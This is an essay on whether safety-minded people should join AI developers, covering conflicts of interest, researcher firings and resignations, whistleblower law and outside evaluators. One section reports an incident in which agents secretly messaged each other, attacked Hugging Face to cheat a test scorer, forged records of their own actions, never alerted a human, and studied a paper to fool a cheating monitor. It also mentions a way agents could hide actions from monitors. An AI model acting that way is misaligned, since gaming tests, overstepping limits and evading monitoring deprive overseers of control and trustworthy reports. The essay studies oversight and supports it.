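Experts disagree about whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. For 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, 11 anonymous experts considered whether such people should be open to these jobs or "steer clear of them", as the question was read on the podcast 80k After Hours.

One of the experts pointed out that nobody has a plan to keep AGI from destroying the world. Another thought there were many considerations of comparable size on both sides. A third wished, with reservations, that companies would slow down somewhat, and a fourth noted that some safety work is closely tied to capabilities.

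One expert estimated the harm from adding one more researcher. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the research workforce by 1/6,000 and bring a two-year result forward by about three hours. The expert thought the skills and influence a safety-minded person could gain were probably worth far more than that harm. But the average conference author is not very comparable to an employee of a leading developer. In the company above, one more capabilities researcher would bring the result forward by about nine hours.

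Eleven people chosen by 80,000 Hours can't represent the field. Anonymity may have made them franker, but it also keeps readers from knowing how many worked for a developer. The question was about capabilities roles, so an expert who opposed those might still approve of a pure safety job.

80,000 Hours ran two follow-up surveys. Drawing on all three, Koehler guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall even when it also speeds up AI, but acknowledges sharp disagreement about which research this applies to. Koehler also tells people who take a safety job to watch for changes to it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles instead.

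### Evidence for the legitimacy effect

A safety team could speed up AI much more through the company's reputation than through its own research. In the example above, 20% of the safety team's effort equaled the work of 20 capabilities researchers. If the team's presence helped the company hire just 1% more capabilities staff, the company would gain another 19.

Remmelt Ellen claims that safety teams attract idealistic recruits, and Amodei lends this some support by saying that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but Ellen agrees with him about the attraction while disagreeing about whether it is good. We can't tell from his remark how many of these recruits work on capabilities, or what they would have done otherwise. An engineer who chooses Anthropic over OpenAI adds little to the industry's total speed, but one who would have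 stayed out of AI adds all of her work. A better test would be whether fewer engineers applied to OpenAI after it broke up its Superalignment team.

There is also evidence that companies use weak safety results to look good. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for citing one part of a bias benchmark as a measure of safety. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with general capability, and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison. Ren and colleagues also suggest, though they did not measure this, that people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. If so, a respected recruit could lend her reputation to work she would not have chosen.

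The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Koehler believes that AI companies, including their governance staff, helped bring about a US executive order on AI safety, which suggests that such staff can strengthen regulation. But Koehler also warns that these employees have a conflict of interest, because they help write the rules for their own company and its competitors. A company might support a mild rule to avoid a stricter one. A reader of Christiano's post also noted that large companies may welcome rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't.

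In 2026 the developers' safety teams did not seem to reassure politicians, who demanded action in response to Coxon's resignation and the anonymous warnings in November. But those employees had spoken out, and a quiet safety team might reassure politicians. Pollsters could test this by giving two groups of voters or legislative aides the same description of a company, mentioning its safety team to only one group, and asking both how much regulation the company needs.

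The legitimacy effect also depends on who joins. A company can probably get most of the benefit from a few well-known people, so an unknown researcher who becomes its 101st safety employee adds little. The first ten safety employees at a careless company might add much more legitimacy, and the good that Shlegeris argues ten people could do on the inside has to outweigh that harm.

### Credible warnings

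Safety staff can also reduce a company's legitimacy by calling for caution. Lawmakers have reason to believe them, because they have seen the unreleased models and many of them would lose money or promotion if the company slowed down. Koehler suggests that a responsible developer could itself test its models for danger and credibly warn others about what it finds. A company without safety researchers would have fewer people able to run those tests or explain the results.

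Such a company would probably not stop developing AI, either. OpenAI ranked first on the Epoch index for most of the two years after it broke up its Superalignment team. This is an imperfect test because OpenAI kept other safety staff, but losing its best-known safety team didn't keep it from leading.

Those who refuse to join can answer that they want a whole community to withdraw its support, which might damage a company's reputation far more than a few resignations did. Such a boycott could make recruitment harder and regulation more likely. But it would also remove the employees best placed to notice a takeoff, and it would put less pressure on companies that care less about their reputation.

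## Whether insiders keep their independence

An insider can give a credible warning only if she still judges her company honestly and can say what she thinks. Working for a developer could weaken this independence. She might underestimate a danger because a delay would cost her money, or because she respects colleagues who aren't worried. She might also see the danger clearly but keep quiet because speaking would break a contract or get her fired.

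These problems need different remedies. Paying a researcher in cash would not change what her friends think, and a whistleblower protection law does not help someone who no longer sees anything to report.

### Owning shares in the company

When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader thought someone who evaluates a model should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe.

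Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. If Anthropic dropped out of the race for safety's sake, its employees could lose a lot of money, and the leaders, who have the most influence, would lose the most. He decided to accept the shares anyway, at least for now. He could donate some of the money, but he also wanted the security and freedom it would give him and his family. He planned to keep thinking about it and give up the shares if he changed his mind.

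An employee's financial stake in continued training can be large. Suppose she has $3 million in shares and expects them to gain 50% over the next year, or to lose 30% if the company stops training for that year. She would then expect the pause to cost her $2.4 million.

cost of the delay to her = $3 million × (1.5 − 0.7) = $2.4 million

That is more than four times the roughly $550,000 that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers, according to another reader. But she can't order a delay by herself. If her advice raised the chance of a delay by 1 percentage point, she would lose only $24,000 on average. A chief executive who made the decision alone would face the whole loss, on a much larger holding.

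A takeoff could greatly increase how much money she stands to lose. If she expected the leading company's shares to rise tenfold, the same delay would cost her about $28 million. The money would be worthless if the model killed everyone, so she has no financial reason to ignore a danger she is sure of. The conflict matters most when she can honestly read the evidence either way.

Another Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected their decisions. This employee had argued internally for measures that would lose the company business, and could not remember thinking about the share price at the time. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence of not having one. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim. A developer could test the claim by giving the same safety results to staff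 with large holdings and staff with none, then asking both groups whether the model was safe to use.

Researchers' conclusions can be closely associated with their financial ties, as reviews of research on passive smoking show. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 such reviews in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The difference remained after they controlled for the reviews' quality, topic, date and peer-review status.

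This does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have chosen scientists who already agreed with it. A developer could likewise hire safety researchers who already trust it. But tobacco companies wanted reviewers to find no harm, whereas Anthropic employs Evan Hubinger to lead alignment science even though he publicly warns that AI could kill everyone. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports a post in which he put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. In the same post, he called the risk from present models low. The tobacco comparison fits better when employees decide whether their company's next model is safe to release, because the company then has a strong interest in their saying yes.

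### Colleagues and status

The employee who felt unaffected by shares admitted to other sources of bias: friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the attraction of being among the few who know what is going on. Another reader agreed that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing might distort judgment more than shares do, but still wanted safety staff to refuse shares and to have a plan for resisting their colleagues' influence.

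Carlsmith had taken some precautions. He had published many of his main views before he joined, so other people can see whether those views change, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He also settled in advance that Anthropic would need to approve what he published about his own work there, but that his other writing would not need approval. If he found he could no longer write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

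Bank supervision offers a longer record of what happens to people who check a company from inside it. American regulators station examiners in the largest banks, often for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. One person told him they saw capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. If that is typical, a six-week takeoff would be long enough for the developer to influence even a new recruit.

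Beim relied on a small number of interviews and had no comparison group, so his report can't show how much harm familiarity did. Removing experienced examiners can also be dangerous. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied American savings institutions after their regulator moved an office in 1983 and lost many of its examiners. Institutions in the affected area then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

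Bank examiners are more like embedded evaluators than like a developer's own staff. They work for a regulator with legal powers, while a safety researcher has no such powers and depends on the company for her salary and promotion, so she is probably under more pressure than an examiner. But many safety researchers took their jobs because they feared AI, and they have friends outside the company who still fear it.

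### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehavior.

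On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. Security staff suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

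OpenAI said the employees it had fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, it also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers deny leaking anything, and describe three different explanations for their dismissals:

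- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

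An OpenAI spokeswoman later said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem, and using Signal was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt also denies leaking the information. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", Scripps News reports.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or what the further breach of trust was, possibly for good legal reasons. Its investigators also questioned other employees, but outsiders don't know whether any of them had used disappearing messages and kept their jobs. If several had, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

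The three researchers' public statements while employed give OpenAI's account some support. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. OpenAI evidently tolerated harsh opinions, at least for a while. But an opinion on X reveals no secrets, and the company may have been much less tolerant of employees who worked closely with outside investigators.

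OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claims he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

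Whatever the motive for the October firings, the lack of an explanation probably makes other employees more cautious. Someone who doesn't know which message got a colleague fired may stop talking to outsiders altogether. Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the reaction is plausible. The three had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to withdraw from outside oversight. It did not do so immediately. Later in October it announced a trial in which METR and Redwood researchers had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems.

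The dismissals came thirty days after The Information's story, so a company could complete a similar investigation during a six-week takeoff. The employees who had argued hardest for outside scrutiny might then be gone when that scrutiny mattered most.

In a comparable dispute, the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra in 2012, after she had spent about seven months as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. She said her managers had punished her for refusing to change a finding critical of Goldman, which the Fed denied. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true.

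### Sharma, Coxon and Robinson

Other researchers resigned in 2026 and explained why. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February. He wrote in a two-page letter that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* connects this with Anthropic's fundraising and military work, but the passage it quotes doesn't mention either. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Without a specific complaint from Sharma, outsiders can't tell whether he had seen a dangerous decision or had come to dislike the work.

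Jacob Coxon's reason for leaving Anthropic in September was more definite, but it was mainly a prediction. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He had been there only four months, so his decision to give up unvested shares is weak evidence of whether someone would give up a holding that had grown for years.

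Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, insiders can keep their judgment and still fail to warn the public, even when no contract silences them.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches at OpenAI, resigned that autumn after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company relied too much on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when something went wrong. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

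Robinson considered staying to change the company's culture. But according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, his team was so busy with current projects that it had little time for anything larger, and he concluded that companies also needed outside pressure. He was still worried when he left, and he had not been fired for speaking out. A fast takeoff would leave staff like him even less time, because models would arrive faster than people could write reports on them.

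### Protections that could work within weeks

| Protection | What it addresses | Use in a six-week takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in cash | Money | Works only if arranged beforehand |
| Pledge to donate shares | Money, partly | Works only if made beforehand |
| No gag clauses, and clear rules on talking to outsiders | Silence | Works from the first day |
| California whistleblower law | Silence | Staff can report at once, but a retaliation case would take longer |
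| EU whistleblower law | Silence | Staff can go public at once if the danger is imminent |
| Promise to resign on stated conditions | Money and colleagues | Works at once if the conditions are easy to observe |

A developer could pay its safety staff entirely in cash while keeping their total pay the same. Carlsmith pointed out that if they gave up their shares without compensation, some strong researchers would choose capabilities jobs instead. Now that Anthropic is a public company, its employees can also sell their shares once any post-listing restrictions have expired, though they would still have a salary to lose.

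A less obvious weakness of donation pledges is that an employee who cares about the charities may want the share price to rise even more than before she pledged. An Anthropic employee explained in the discussion of Carlsmith's post that the company matches early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings. Suppose the employee with $3 million in shares has pledged half under these terms, and the company's contribution also varies with the share price. A year's delay now costs her personally $1.2 million instead of $2.4 million, but it also reduces total donations from $9 million to $4.2 million.

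Contracts can silence people after they leave. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. But removing such a clause doesn't allow anyone to reveal trade secrets. In October the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to clearly state how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would take little effort, and employees could rely on them from the day a takeoff began.

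California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. That list doesn't include METR or journalists, so the law would not clearly have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. It probably wouldn't cover a pretraining researcher such as Coxon either. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously and give them monthly updates, but a six-week takeoff might allow only one update. A protected employee could report on the first day, but a court could take many months to decide whether the company had punished her for it.

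The EU's whistleblower rules let a company take up to three months to respond to an internal report. But if staff reasonably believe that a breach of EU law poses an imminent danger to the public, they may go public immediately and keep their protection. This exception would suit a fast takeoff better than California's law does. However, American and British developers do most of their frontier research outside the EU, and it is unclear how much the rules would help someone working in San Francisco.

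An employee can also promise in advance to resign under certain conditions, before money and colleagues can change her mind, but choosing the conditions is hard. Holden Karnofsky has said that he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask whether a pause would persuade governments or rivals to act. That approach is sensible, but a biased person could easily conclude that the time to stop hasn't come. A promise to leave if the company lets a model approve its own training runs would be much easier to check.

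A safety researcher who resigned would lose access to the evidence, and her resignation would worry managers less once AI did most of the research. She might do better to promise to report to the attorney general first and resign only if the company carries on.

### Outsiders who depend on developers

Researchers who work outside AI developers may still depend on their money. Anthropic's staff have promised large donations, some of which will probably go to AI safety groups. Two of the field's largest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. Suppose a nonprofit spends $5 million a year and gets half of it from one developer's employees. If the developer's shares fell by 30% and donations fell by the same proportion, the nonprofit would lose $750,000, enough to employ three researchers at $250,000 each. Its director would have a financial reason to hope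 the developer did not slow down, even if its staff were all paid in cash.

Evaluators who take no money from a developer still need its permission to see unreleased models. A harsh report might lose them that access, and the company may restrict what they can learn or publish. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access close to an employee's in October, it told its own employees not to share information about "model architectures", the internal designs of its models. Anthropic said there was a high risk that this information would leak. But Balesni had been trying to warn people about designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. An evaluator could notice that a model had stopped writing out its reasoning, but might not learn about the design early enough to object.

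METR's staff at Anthropic also have office space there and use the company's internal tools, so they could come to share their hosts' outlook, as some bank examiners did. METR could reduce this risk by rotating people between developers, but it would have to do so before a takeoff, because a new team would need weeks to learn a company's systems. Even a fully independent evaluator depends on what employees are willing to say. After her dismissal, Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

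Outsiders have some protection that insiders lack. A nonprofit can limit how much it accepts in donations from any one developer's staff, and an evaluator that works with several developers can survive losing access to one. A government institute doesn't need donations, though the British one relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing. If a law guaranteed that access, a company could not withdraw it in response to a bad report.

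## What outsiders can do once a takeoff has begun

A legal right of access helps outsiders only if they can use it before the takeoff ends. How quickly they can use it depends largely on what they arranged beforehand.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long outsiders can take. No takeoff was under way, but most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased model running on one company's computers, and the outsiders who investigated needed that company's permission.

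### From the attack to the public report

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to steal a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

On July 20, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably behind the attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from Redwood Research, later spent six days in OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the other dates in this table.

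| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents set up their main message board | 3 days before |
| July 11 | Agents begin attacking Hugging Face | 0 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks them out | 2 |
| July 20 | OpenAI identifies its agents | 9 |
| July 29 | OpenAI and METR agree on an investigation, and the first visit begins | 18 |
| August 5–6 | Second visit | 25–26 |
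| August 15–16 | Third visit | 35–36 |
| August 26 | METR publishes its report | 46 |

A two-week window would have closed on July 25, four days before the investigators had an agreement, and a six-week window on August 22, four days before the public could read the report. A three-month window would have left 45 days to act on the findings, and a one-year window would have left more than ten months.

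OpenAI had some of the findings much sooner than the public because the investigators gave it a first private report before their second visit. The company therefore had outside advice by day 25 at the latest, with at least 17 days of a six-week window left.

A dangerous model in a takeoff might be harder to notice than OpenAI's agents, which attacked another company. That company saw the intrusion and shut them out, but a model that misbehaved only inside its developer would leave no outside victim to raise the alarm. There were also signs before the attack: the agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and on July 4 they overloaded the software store and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, wiped the store and restarted its experiments on July 7. The public report came at least 87 days after the agents began using the message boards.

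### What the investigators found and could not see

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did.

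At least 96 agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, mostly in small tests. One ran a harmless command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found no larger deception, though they acknowledged that they might have missed a successful one.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got transcripts and spoke in depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution against another attack, but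 it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also ended on July 13, although agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that date.

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Only on the third did they receive a set that covered nearly all of the relevant agents. They expanded and revised their report substantially after each new visit. Publishing on August 1 would have given the public an account 25 days sooner, but a less reliable one.

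Nobody could have read all the evidence, because many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If a typical one had two million, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it and 65 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose copies made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. They made mistakes, tended to describe the attackers' behavior too charitably, and could have misled the investigators on purpose, though nobody caught them doing so. In a takeoff, there would be even more to read, and outsiders would have to trust AI more. Using another developer's model would give outsiders some independence, but a company might refuse to show its records to a rival's model.

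Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. If later agents hide their actions better, detection will probably take longer than nine days.

### Methods and plans adopted beforehand

Outsiders can contribute fastest through methods the developer already uses when the takeoff begins. A monitoring method, for example, can raise an alarm within minutes, and its inventor needs no access at that point. But the developer's managers can refuse to adopt the method or switch it off later.

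METR's plan for investigating incidents shows how such preparation saves time. METR published the plan on July 28 and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resembled questions in the plan. The talks must have begun before the plan was published, but nobody had to design an investigation from scratch during a crisis.

Outsiders can also improve a developer's defenses directly. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, in a pilot separate from the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood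 had not checked the fixes. If the fixes work, OpenAI will still benefit from them during a takeoff, even with no outsiders inside the company.

Exportable research can also spread between companies. Amodei counts on this in what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies adopt safety methods that a competitor has published.

ExploitGym shows what can go wrong when a company borrows a published method. It estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked hardest for ways to cheat. A developer therefore needs people who can find such faults before it runs a test on tens of thousands of agents.

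The agents also read the ExploitGym paper, which helped them work out how to forge flags and led them to expect that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool that scorer, which OpenAI had never switched on. Publishing a safety method in full may likewise help a model defeat it. Outsiders could share the sensitive details only with developers, but then fewer people could check whether the method works.

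### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can start work on the first day of a takeoff, because she already has a desk, a computer and permission to ask questions. In the earlier hypothetical timetable, she needed 22 days, compared with 103 for an ordinary outsider. But the company decides what she may see and can ask her to leave.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". He wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

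By mid-October, Anthropic had admitted six METR researchers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without the company's approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

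OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with three of the OpenAI agreements.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own assessments, without customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
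| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

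METR's first job under its agreement with OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman pledged. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. thezvi still welcomes the agreements as a first step. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October see them as a retreat. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them employee-level access.

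Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which would alert readers to a dispute, but the employee's warning would remain secret.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, though some of its evaluators have ties to it. It pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. METR's team has no such conflict, but because Anthropic excludes model architecture, readers may still not learn of an important danger.

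Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same announcement the best news he had seen all week. In the Hugging Face investigation, three outsiders learned a great deal in six days but could check only a small part of it themselves, which supports both views.

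Companies can't set up such teams once a takeoff has started. OpenAI took 65 days after Altman's pledge to sign its agreements, which is longer than a six-week takeoff would last. Short contracts create a similar problem. If Apollo's four-month agreement began on the day it signed, its team will leave in mid-March 2027 unless OpenAI renews the agreement, and nobody would be in its place during a takeoff in April.

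### If the developer withdraws access

Sceptics expect developers to withdraw access when it matters most. A company in a takeoff would have more valuable secrets than ever, busier staff and perhaps more to be embarrassed about. The Straits Times reports that companies already worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could also limit access without expelling anyone by taking a week to answer each question, which would use up half of a two-week window.

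Evaluators who fear losing access may also soften what they write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their judgments during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, where a copy appears as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes, if necessary by law.

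One reply is that an expulsion would be a warning. METR may publicly explain what kind of material Anthropic has removed from its reports and whether it agrees with the removal, so it could presumably also announce that it had lost access. Evaluators could speed this up by publishing a one-line statement every week that they still had access. If a statement didn't appear, outsiders would know within seven days that something had changed. In the hypothetical timetable, cutting an outsider's detection time from 45 days to seven would let him finish on day 65. But he would know only that a company had cut off access, and might spend much of that time finding out why.

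Another reply is that OpenAI invited its investigators back twice during an embarrassing incident and gave them more data each time, which is evidence of good faith. But the attack was over by then and the main model was offline, so OpenAI had less to lose by being candid than it would have during a takeoff.

Insiders can lose their access too, as OpenAI's dismissals in October showed. An outside evaluator has some advantage because the company doesn't employ her and other developers may still want her work.

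A law would address the sceptics' objections better. On November 30, Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to admit embedded evaluators. To work in a takeoff, such a law would need a penalty that takes effect within days, because a fine the following year would do little to deter a company that expected to be far ahead of everyone in two months. A rule that the company's newest model must stop running whenever evaluators are locked out would be a stronger deterrent, provided that somebody could enforce it.

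### Government testing

Government testers need a copy of the model or a connection to it, and help from the developer's technical staff, who can explain its safeguards. The developer can currently refuse both. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, rely on agreements with companies, and neither has a general legal power to demand a model or stop a company from using one. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after their release.

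Agreements to let outsiders test a model before its release also don't require a company to allow testing of a model it keeps for its own research, even if that is its best one. The British institute's findings on Mythos came at least 48 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model, and might never have come if Anthropic had kept it secret.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI's ability to automate research in ways that increase the other dangers. Either a government agency or licensed private groups could run them, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

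His November proposals go further. According to Mathur, they would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or starting to use it internally, and would let regulators block either step. A government would need this power in a fast takeoff, because the danger would come from a model that the company had no plans to sell. thezvi objects that the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. He argues that what matters is whether a bad result has consequences.

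### When companies keep their best models

Outsiders who have no agreement with a developer depend on the models that companies sell. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the autumn so that its safety and security work could keep up. The pause makes it harder for criminals to misuse the new models, but it also leaves university researchers testing older ones. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a six-month delay puts outsiders as far behind as a one-year delay used to.

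Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that rules for how AI companies use their own models internally seemed to be missing altogether. It warned that, before outsiders knew, a company might lose control of a misaligned model it had put to work on AI research, or a few people might use internal models to gain great power.

The July attack was an early example of danger from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model involved as highly capable and internal-only, though comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A university researcher could have studied Sol for months without learning how the internal model behaved. Her methods for monitoring Sol might also have worked on the internal model, but she couldn't have confirmed that they did.

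A company can withhold a model from the public and still let outsiders test it. In a summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used company computers that never left the building, and someone accompanied them on site. Universities could send researchers on the same terms. This would protect the company's secrets fairly well, but only the few people the company had approved could take part, and they would have to be there before the takeoff.

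### Advice to officials

An adviser needs evidence, permission to share it and an official who will listen. But the company may keep the evidence confidential, and the official may not respond. When all three are in place, advice can quickly lead to action. Burnham, for example, acted publicly within three days of asking the AI Security Institute for its view.

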